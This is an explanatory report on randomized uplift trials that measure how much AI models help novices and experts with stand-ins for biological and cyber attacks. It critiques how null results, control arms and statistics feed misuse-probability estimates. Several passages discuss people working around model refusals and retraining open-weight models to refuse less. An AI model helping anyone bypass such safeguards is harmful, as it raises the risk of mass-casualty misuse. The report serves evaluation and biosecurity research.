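# What AI uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity say about the probability of catastrophic misuse

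## What an uplift trial measures and where it enters a misuse estimate

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and write computer code. This can help a student or a security engineer, but it could also help someone start an epidemic or break into a company's network. Governments and AI companies want to know how likely it is that somebody will use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Because nobody has done so yet, they cannot calculate a rate from past cases. Their estimates rest mostly on analogies with past terrorism, expert judgement, and extrapolation from what models can do in tests.

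Uplift trials are among the few experiments that bear on the probability of catastrophic misuse. They assign people to work on a task with or without an AI model and compare the results. The task is usually a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. Uplift is how much access to the model changes a person's performance, compared with other available tools such as the internet. These trials inform only the part of an AI catastrophe estimate that covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, not the risk that an AI system causes a disaster on its own.

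*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, applies the term to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. The AI company OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, which is not a change in human performance. A claim that a model gives "little uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was compared.

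### A trial in numbers

Suppose researchers recruit 200 students who have never worked in a laboratory and give them all the same task. They randomly assign 100 to work with an AI model and the internet (the AI arm) and 100 to work with the internet only (the control arm). After two months, 50 students in the AI arm and 30 in the control arm have succeeded. The percentage-point uplift is the AI arm's success rate minus the control arm's, which here is 50% − 30%, or 20 points. The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, which here is 50% / 30%, or about 1.67. ("Risk" is a term from medical statistics and in these trials refers to success at the task, not danger.) Random assignment matters because if the students had chosen their own arm, the keener ones might all have picked the AI, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the model from the effect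 of keenness.

If the task were much harder, so that 1 student in 100 succeeded without AI and 3 in 100 with it, the uplift would be only 2 points, a tenth of the previous figure, but the risk ratio would be 3, nearly twice the previous one. Ranking the two results by risk ratio instead of percentage points would therefore make the harder task look more worrying than the easier one. In groups of 100, 2 points is also a difference of only two students, which could easily arise by chance, so statistical power (the probability that a study detects an effect that exists) is a constant problem with hard tasks.

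Real trials show the same split. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a working laboratory. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, one of which was cell culture. Neither difference in the lower half of the table was statistically significant when the researchers counted all randomized participants.

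| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Percentage-point uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, hard | 1% | 3% | +2 | 3.0 |
| Invented, easier | 30% | 50% | +20 | 1.67 |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks together | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |

Both measures depend on what the control arm can use. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control arm could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network. Of the 76 people in that arm, 4 admitted to occasional use of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists the usual sources of contamination: participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours, they can talk to each other, and search engines increasingly have AI built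 in. Each of these tends to shrink the difference between the arms. As AI spreads into ordinary tools, a trial may also compare a new model with a control arm that already has last year's model. It may then find little uplift even though both arms can do far more than novices once could.

### The chain from ability to harm

To get from a success rate to a misuse estimate one has to multiply it by several other things. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors: the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits success into a laboratory part and an operational part, because someone who can make a pathogen on a laboratory bench may still fail to obtain materials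 or to avoid the police. Put together, the chain runs:

expected harm per year = people able to attempt an attack × attempts per person per year × technical success × operational success × spread or damage

"Able to attempt" means here that a person has the money and the basic education, not that the person would succeed.

| Link | What it covers | What an uplift trial adds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attempt an attack | Numbers with the means and schooling to try | Nothing |
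| Rate of attempts | How many of them try in a given year | Nothing: participants try because researchers ask them to |
| Technical success | Whether the pathogen or the intrusion works | A direct measurement, on stand-in tasks |
| Operational success | Materials, secrecy, delivery, evading defenders | Some evidence, mainly from experts' scores of written plans |
| Spread or damage | Deaths or losses after a success | Nothing |

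Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose a million people have the means and one in a million tries each year, which makes one attempt a year. Technical success is 1%, operational success is 50%, and one release in five starts an epidemic. The product is 0.001 epidemics a year, or one every thousand years. If AI raises technical success to 3% and changes nothing else, the product rises to 0.003, or about one every 330 years. Because the other links stay the same, the trial's risk ratio of 3 also triples the expected number of epidemics. If technical success had instead gone from 30% to 50%, the product would have risen from 0.03 to 0.05, a smaller multiple but ten times the increase in epidemics. The risk ratio therefore gives only the relative increase in danger. A policymaker weighing costs against lives needs the absolute increase, which is the percentage-point uplift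 multiplied by everything else in the chain.

If the true rate of attempts is one in ten million, every result above falls by a factor of ten, and no improvement to the trial would reveal the mistake. Righetti grades the public evidence for each of his factors, and he rates it "low" for laboratory success, the share of people who would pursue such an attack, and the chance that a release leads to sustained spread. A trial can improve the evidence for only the first of these, which is still useful because experts disagree sharply about it.

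The assumption that AI "alters nothing else" also matters a good deal. Righetti notes that AI might lower the cost of an attack, strengthen an attacker's motivation, or give more people the idea. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. A trial that gives every participant one fixed task measures efficacy uplift. If an AI model left the success rate unchanged but let each criminal launch ten times as many attacks, such a trial would produce a null result even though harm would rise tenfold.

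A trial with good attendance may overstate how often real novices succeed, with or without AI, because real novices may give up sooner. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti guesses that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would keep going for three. Such a trial may also miss any effect AI has in keeping discouraged people at work.

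### What the participants do

Trials set different tasks, the simplest of which is answering questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of this kind, in which ten people without a science background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding and multi-step computer tasks. Such studies are comparatively easy to run, and they show whether a novice can get a correct answer out of a model. Most attacks require that ability, but it is never enough on its own to carry one out.

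In other trials, participants produce a written plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Separate expert panels scored the science and the operational side without knowing which plans had AI help. The study also measured separately how much a model helps someone write a plan from scratch and how much it helps someone revise an existing one, two effects that a simpler design would confuse. Written plans provide evidence about the operational link, which laboratory trials mostly miss. But nobody carries out the plans, so a plan's "probability of success" is an expert's opinion of what is written.

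Trials of physical or live execution measure whether what participants attempt works. One is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. Another is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants worked through simulated attacks. Execution tests tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into text. These trials still cover less than an attack would. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to acquire without attracting notice.

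Finally, researchers can give the AI tools and a goal and let it act alone. This is not strictly an uplift trial, because it measures the model's success rate rather than a change in a person's performance. The result also enters the misuse estimate differently. If a model can complete an attack unaided, its user's skill hardly matters, and a user who can run many copies at once changes the rate of attempts as well as the rate of success.

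### Whom the participants stand for

Uplift studies cannot recruit real attackers. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run these studies and found that they rely on proxies such as students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an adversary's. Interpreting any result therefore requires judging which class of attacker the proxies resemble.

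Most trials use novices, people with little or no training in the field, but the cutoff varies by study. For their biological scenario, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology and excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, half of them from biological fields. In Righetti's taxonomy, the next level up is trained individuals, meaning one to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps access to a university facility, and a budget between $10,000 and $1 million. Expert teams have up to tens of such specialists and as much as $100 million. State programmes can have purpose-built facilities and budgets in the billions. The term "expert actor" covers everyone in this list who already has professional skill, whether they work alone, in a team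 or for a state.

The classes differ so much in size that a smaller percentage-point uplift can have the larger effect. Righetti puts the number of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and the necessary money at about 150,000, and the number with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and the money at about 20 million. At the invented rates, a rise from 30% to 50% among people with doctorates would add 30,000 capable people, while a rise from 1% to 3% among people with undergraduate degrees would add 400,000. He also assumes that people with doctorates are about ten times as likely to try, which nearly cancels the difference. Novices would use AI to acquire skills that experts already have, whereas a state programme has those skills and would want something new. Trials with novices therefore measure the spread of existing skills and are poor evidence about what experts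 could newly achieve.

### In what sense a trial is an anchor

Given these gaps, a trial's measured result can constrain only one term of a misuse estimate. When 5 of 76 novices (6.6%) complete a set of laboratory tasks using only the internet, that figure measures technical success among similar people on similar tasks, not the probability that anyone will release a virus.

The control arm's result can be as useful to a misuse estimate as the uplift. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial writes for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the ability of unaided novices had been a major point of disagreement among experts, and that a future trial with an uplift of, say, 15 points will be easier to interpret now that a baseline exists. Few data of this kind exist for the other terms in the chain. Murray and colleagues note that data on harm from AI are scarce, with a partial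 exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies only to the product of all the terms, and it doesn't cover the risk from the next model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That may well be a better use of money for someone designing safeguards. But anyone estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse needs a number for the chance of technical success, and without a trial that number will come from intuition.

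*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a useful template sentence for reporting such numbers, which names the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly as follows: among 153 novices, those with access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet completed three core tasks at a rate 1.4 percentage points lower over eight weeks than those with the internet alone. Broader claims need further evidence. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that a lack of uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. The same practitioner complained that people confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they will use it once a model has been on the market for a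 few years. A decision to release a model depends on both, but a trial measures only today's performance.

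## What null results exclude in trials of written attack plans

In January 2024, two research groups published randomized trials in which people planned biological attacks, or parts of them, with and without AI. Neither group found a statistically significant uplift. A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it had too few participants to detect one, and these two cases should change a misuse estimate by very different amounts. Many readers went further than the data allowed and concluded that the models of the time gave no help. For example, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was headed *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, and a newsletter item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, reported "negligible additional risk".

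### Two null results of unequal value

Suppose that 50 people write attack plans, half of them with an AI model, and that experts pass or fail each plan. Five of the 25 plans written without the model pass (20%), as do seven of the 25 written with it (28%). The uplift is 8 percentage points, but that is a difference of only two plans, and another 50 people might well have produced a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Here it runs from about −16 to +32 points.

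The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This means that the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference, is above 5%. The trial therefore hasn't shown whether the AI helps. An uplift of 20 percentage points, which would double the success rate, lies well inside the interval. The trial excludes only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to 60%.

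Researchers can work out statistical power before recruiting anyone. If AI doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 25 people per arm would find a significant difference only about one time in three. With 400 per arm, it would almost always find one.

| Invented trial | People per arm | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift (points) | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
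| A | 25 | 20% | 28% | +8 | −16 to +32 | No |
| B | 400 | 20% | 21% | +1 | −5 to +7 | No |
| C | 400 | 20% | 28% | +8 | +2 to +14 | Yes |

Trials A and B both end in a null result. A forecaster can rule out an uplift of much more than 7 points after B, but can't rule out 30 points after A. Trial C has the same success rates as A but sixteen times as many people, and its result is significant.

### Fifteen teams

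An earlier classroom exercise gave some support to the worry that these trials tested. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exercise included no comparison with what the students could have found on the internet.

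*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, added the missing control group. Its 45 researchers, in 15 "cells" of three, played non-state attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. Four cells had only the internet, and the other eleven also had one of two unnamed language models, in its summer 2023 version. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

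Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). Mouton and colleagues then calculated a viability score as the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. This makes sense because an attack needs both the biology and the operation to work. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations would score 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5.

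They found no significant difference in viability. Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier trials gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, 64% of such trials would still have shown a gap at least as large as the observed one. The size of the gap is available only second-hand, from a certification company called AI CERTs. It reports that the cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only cells. Cells using one model scored 0.12 points higher, and cells using the other scored 0.56 lower. The overall gap is the simple average of the gaps for the two models, which suggests that the comparison covered only the twelve cells of standard composition, eight with AI and four without.

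If these numbers are right, and the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. That would exclude an improvement of two points on the nine-point scale, which is a tighter limit than one might expect from so small a trial. But the limit rests on 15 plans written by 45 participants, and only four of the plans came from the control arm. Having eight graders per plan reduces the noise in the grading but can't correct for differences between teams, which Mouton and colleagues think probably mattered much more than access to a language model.

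The three remaining cells had no counterpart in the control arm. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and the third of people who knew language models very well but lacked biological or operational experience. AI CERTs reports that this third cell wrote the highest-scoring plan. One plan is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that in 2023 people were limited more by their skill with the model than by the help it could give.

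Mouton and colleagues also concluded more broadly that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could assist with. A null difference alone can't support this, since two groups that both wrote excellent plans would show no difference either. The conclusion depends on the plans having been poor, and even then it doesn't indicate how soon better models might be able to help. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not measure how far the models fell short of the knowledge an attacker needs.

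### A gain of 0.88 points

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people worked individually instead of in teams. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of the biologists and half of the students had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones had AI help.

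| Cohort | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | Research-only, answers without refusing | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | Standard, with safeguards | +0.25 | +0.41 |

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant and called the uplift "at most" mild. But whether the biologists' gain counts as significant depends on the choice of statistical method. A researcher who runs twenty tests of a useless drug at the 5% level should expect about one significant result by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and cohort. With five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, that could mean 50 tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

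A threshold this strict greatly reduces a trial's power to detect real effects. Effect sizes can be expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 25 people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the ordinary threshold and about 1.1 at the corrected one. Few educational aids improve performance by that much in an afternoon.

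OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple tests. OpenAI doesn't say which cohort this applies to, but the biologists' gain was more than three times the students'. Someone who looks at many outcomes and reports the best one will find effects that aren't there, so there is a good reason for the correction, and a footnote is no substitute for a test chosen in advance. But the correction guards against a false positive in any one of many comparisons, whereas the question for policy was whether GPT-4 helped overall, and total accuracy is the obvious measure of that. OpenAI also notes that standard methods aim to minimize false positives, while in a test meant as an early warning a false negative may be much worse.

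The footnote also bounds the effect. If a gain of 0.88 points passes an uncorrected one-sided test with 25 people per arm, the kind OpenAI used, its 95% interval runs at most from slightly below zero to about 1.9 points. The study therefore excludes a transformation of expert performance on these tasks but gives weak evidence of a modest improvement, so "negligible additional risk" is a poor summary. OpenAI itself interpreted the results as indicating that the research version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

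The trial can't show whether experts gain more than students, because the two cohorts used different versions of the model. A search for typical refusal phrases matched about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists', and OpenAI noticed that students spent a lot of time trying to get past refusals. The students were also more educated than intended, with a median age of 25. Part of the gain in completeness scores may be a difference in note-taking, because language models write at length, while a person with a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

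### From no significant uplift to no added risk

Peppin and colleagues published the most thorough sceptical account of this evidence at the end of 2024. They tabulated four studies and noted that every one with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. They concluded that the language models available to the public at the time did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan and conduct a biological attack. They also argued that information is only an early step towards an attack, which still requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill that a chatbot doesn't provide.

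Of these two arguments, the one from the null results is weaker. Sixteen trials with the same result as trial A above would together amount to trial C, which is significant. Yet a table of their verdicts would show sixteen null results and no positive ones, which would look like overwhelming evidence against uplift. Counting verdicts leaves out the size and direction of each result. In the actual trials, the RAND estimate was slightly negative and the OpenAI estimates were positive.

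Researchers describe the results differently. Peppin and colleagues record a test of Claude 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as showing "minor uplift" of unclear significance, while Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's trial of that model, with 30 experts, as showing no significant uplift. The studies also weren't fully independent, because the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three that Peppin and colleagues say included an internet comparison. A flaw in how it set or scored tasks could have affected them all.

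This reflects a disagreement about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who see a danger. OpenAI's point about false negatives shifts it toward those who doubt the danger. Neither rule works for estimating a probability, because the estimator has to give a number whether or not anyone has met a burden. It is more sensible to use the measured effect together with its interval. For 2024, that means a small expected uplift in planning, some chance of a moderate one, and very little chance of a huge one.

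The argument from the later steps does not depend on significance tests, and it has held up better. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions were easier to find online than its researchers had expected. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, something other than access to instructions must be holding most would-be attackers back. But this argument limits the absolute danger more than the relative change, because the probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of each step from ability to harm. Better planning would raise that product unless planning was never an obstacle for the people concerned. Peppin and colleagues did not go as far as some who cited the null results. They call biological harm from AI a future risk and say that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

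More time on the same questions would probably have changed little in OpenAI's 2024 trial. Participants had five hours under supervision, but 98 of the 100 finished in time, and the median time was about three hours. The short session did restrict the trial to questions that people could answer in half an hour, and a real attacker would not have such a limit. Session length is even less of a concern in the 2024 RAND study, where the cells had seven weeks.

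Refusals are a more serious problem. The RAND cells used models with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered some cells. A null result under those conditions applies to the model and its safeguards together. That may be the right measure for an ordinary customer, but it probably underestimates, by an amount the trial can't establish, how much the model could help an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards or has a copy without them.

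### Amazon's four domains

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, later addressed some of these problems with a much larger trial of an unreleased model, involving 527 non-expert planners. In the biological part, 90 people spent a six-hour day writing a plan with a conventional search engine, and 49 others did so with the model. Half of the 90 returned for a four-hour second day to revise their plans with the model's help. The researchers call the difference between the two sets of first-day plans generative uplift, and the change in the returning participants' own plans revisionist uplift.

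The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the difference had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, amount to at least a tenth of the measure's range, and pass the tests for both generative and revisionist uplift. The size requirement is useful because it separates whether an effect exists from whether it is large enough to matter. A tenth of the range would be roughly 0.8 points on RAND's scale and 0.9 on OpenAI's. By that standard, the RAND result comes close to excluding material uplift from the models of 2023, if the second-hand figures are right. The OpenAI result for biologists does not come close, because the measured gain was 0.88 points, just under the threshold.

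Of the four types of weapon, only the radiological one met the criteria.

| Domain | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery, technical panel | Chance of delivery, operational panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

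*The last two columns give the experts' average estimate that an AI-assisted plan would succeed in delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the smuggled material.*

With groups of 90 and 49, the biological comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation before the correction. It was more sensitive than OpenAI's trial, but still far from sensitive. Requiring two successes also lowers the power. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would succeed only 64% of the time. The model may therefore still have had an effect where the finding was "no material uplift". In the chemical domain, it improved the operational side of existing plans, but not the science. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results were both significant but in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help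 would have been misleading.

The third column shows why the quality of a model's output is a poor measure of uplift. Graders judged the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans to be at least equal to an expert's, but the study found no material uplift for chemical plans. Good instruction adds little if the people receiving it could have got as far with a search engine or couldn't apply what they were taught.

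The last two columns show how far experts can disagree about whether a written plan would succeed. Two panels read the same biological plans, and one put the chance of success at 7% while the other put it at 25%. Their average estimates for the chance of mass casualties were 2.6% and 19.6%, more than a sevenfold difference. We can't check which panel was closer, because nobody will carry out the plans, so using either panel's estimate as the probability of success in a misuse estimate would be a mistake. The difference between two trial arms is safer to use, since a panel that overestimates one arm will often overestimate the other too. But that difference can mislead if graders reward fluent, detailed prose, because a language model writes that way whether or not the plan is sound.

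After the trial, Amazon trained the model further not to give the kinds of help that had raised the radiological scores, and updated its content filters. When the test was repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This null result is useful to Amazon's customers, but it is evidence about the safeguards. The first test had already shown what the model could do without them.

### Uplift over what?

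All the controlled trials so far in this section compared AI with the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares two AI models. Reflection AI is an American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Before releasing its model Beam, it had ten people without a scientific education use Beam and ten others use Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and could use only their assigned model. The trial had no arm without AI.

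An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, and says it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

Even this is too strong. A low score with AI does limit the possible uplift over any baseline, because scores can't fall below zero, and most of these scores were the lowest possible. But one success in ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 45%. And the Kimi user who scored 56 either could have done so with a search engine or got substantial help from the model. An internet-only arm would have helped show which was more likely.

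The comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret. In a separate test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. On two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens, Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3. The lower scores of Beam's users may therefore be due more to its refusals than to gaps in its knowledge. This matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because people who download it can retrain it to refuse less.

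A trial that uses an existing model as the baseline, instead of the internet, estimates how much the new model adds to what people can already get, rather than how much more capable they are than they would be without any model. This is a reasonable comparison for a company deciding whether to publish, because if Kimi K3 is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding an equally helpful model would prevent little misuse. Reflection AI's safety framework uses this comparison and rates a model "Limited" if it brings no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

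Estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse, however, requires the total uplift over the internet, which can become large through a series of small additions. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and that each new model raises the rate by 2 points over the previous model. After ten releases the rate is 25%. Ten trials, each using the previous model as its baseline, would have found uplifts of 2 points, which no trial of the sizes described here could distinguish from zero. Every developer could truthfully report a null result even though the total uplift had reached 20 points. The problem is worse if one release raises the rate sharply, because later models that only match it will show no uplift.

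A trial with three arms would avoid most of the difficulty. One arm would use a conventional search engine, one the best model already available, and one the new model. The developer could compare the last two arms to estimate the new model's marginal contribution, and a forecaster could compare the first and last to estimate the total. This design would need 50% more participants than a two-arm trial of the same statistical power, and OpenAI described the cost of even its two-arm study as considerable.

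## From answering questions to working in a laboratory

The experts who scored written attack plans could only guess whether the plans would work. Trials that measure results directly have a different problem, which is that AI may help people with a stand-in task without helping them as much with the act itself. The difference between the two gains is the proxy gap. Two studies from February 2026 give some idea of its size. Both tested whether novices did better with the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In one study, novices solved problems at a computer and did several times better with AI. In the other, they worked in a laboratory, and those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks slightly less often than those without.

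### At a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices eight kinds of task. The ten participants without a science background worked on about 200 questions from six question sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers compared the same people under both conditions but did not randomize them. The 47 participants with scientific training usually did one coding task each, and the researchers randomly assigned who could use AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants recorded their best guess every half hour. Guesses made with AI improved over time on most task sets, while those made without it hardly changed.

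The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. METR recounts that in early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on VCT questions from their own specialities. That result is a large part of why people wanted laboratory trials. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. With five statements, someone who flipped a coin for each would get the whole set right about 3% of the time. Novices without AI scored 5.1%, which is not much better than guessing.

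| Task set | Novices with AI | Others on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
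| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | Models alone 10.7% on average |
| Long-Form Virology (a 13-hour design task) | 53.4% | Novices without AI 58.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported rise from roughly 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level, or by 12 or 13 percentage points. That is still a large effect, and chance is unlikely to explain it. But ten people gave most of the answers, and some participants had experience testing and prompting language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

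The researchers could also compare novices with experts on four of the task sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes for the same kind of question.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, they scored nearly twice as high. A novice could have pasted in the question and copied out the answer, so many participants must have rejected correct answers or asked for something less useful. The main exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices using models outscored even the best model alone.

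The 13-hour task is the only one of the eight sets on which AI brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that describes the method, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read it instead of searching the literature. If so, much of AI's help on the other sets came from finding and condensing the right source, and AI will provide little uplift over a control group that already has that source.

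The study is also known for the claim that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The researchers used language models to label what participants wrote about their work, and 89.6% is the share whose comments showed no sign of such difficulty. This is weak evidence, because participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The labels also look unreliable, since they record a refusal by an AI model for 22.1% of participants working without AI, compared with 24.7% of those working with it. The scores are better evidence, because they show that people got useful answers to these questions while the safeguards were on.

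### In a laboratory

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial to test whether AI helps novices do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants worked with harmless materials on five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (using a virus that cannot replicate by itself). Pipetting served as a warm-up, and RNA quantification came last.

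Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out what materials they needed and find them in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from the two arms so that the assessors could not tell who had used AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to an arm. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

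| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

The last row is the primary outcome. Nine people achieved it, five in the control arm and four in the AI arm. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

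Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core sequence, many more than did. About 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting such a difference. At the actual control rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, which is nine or ten people instead of five.

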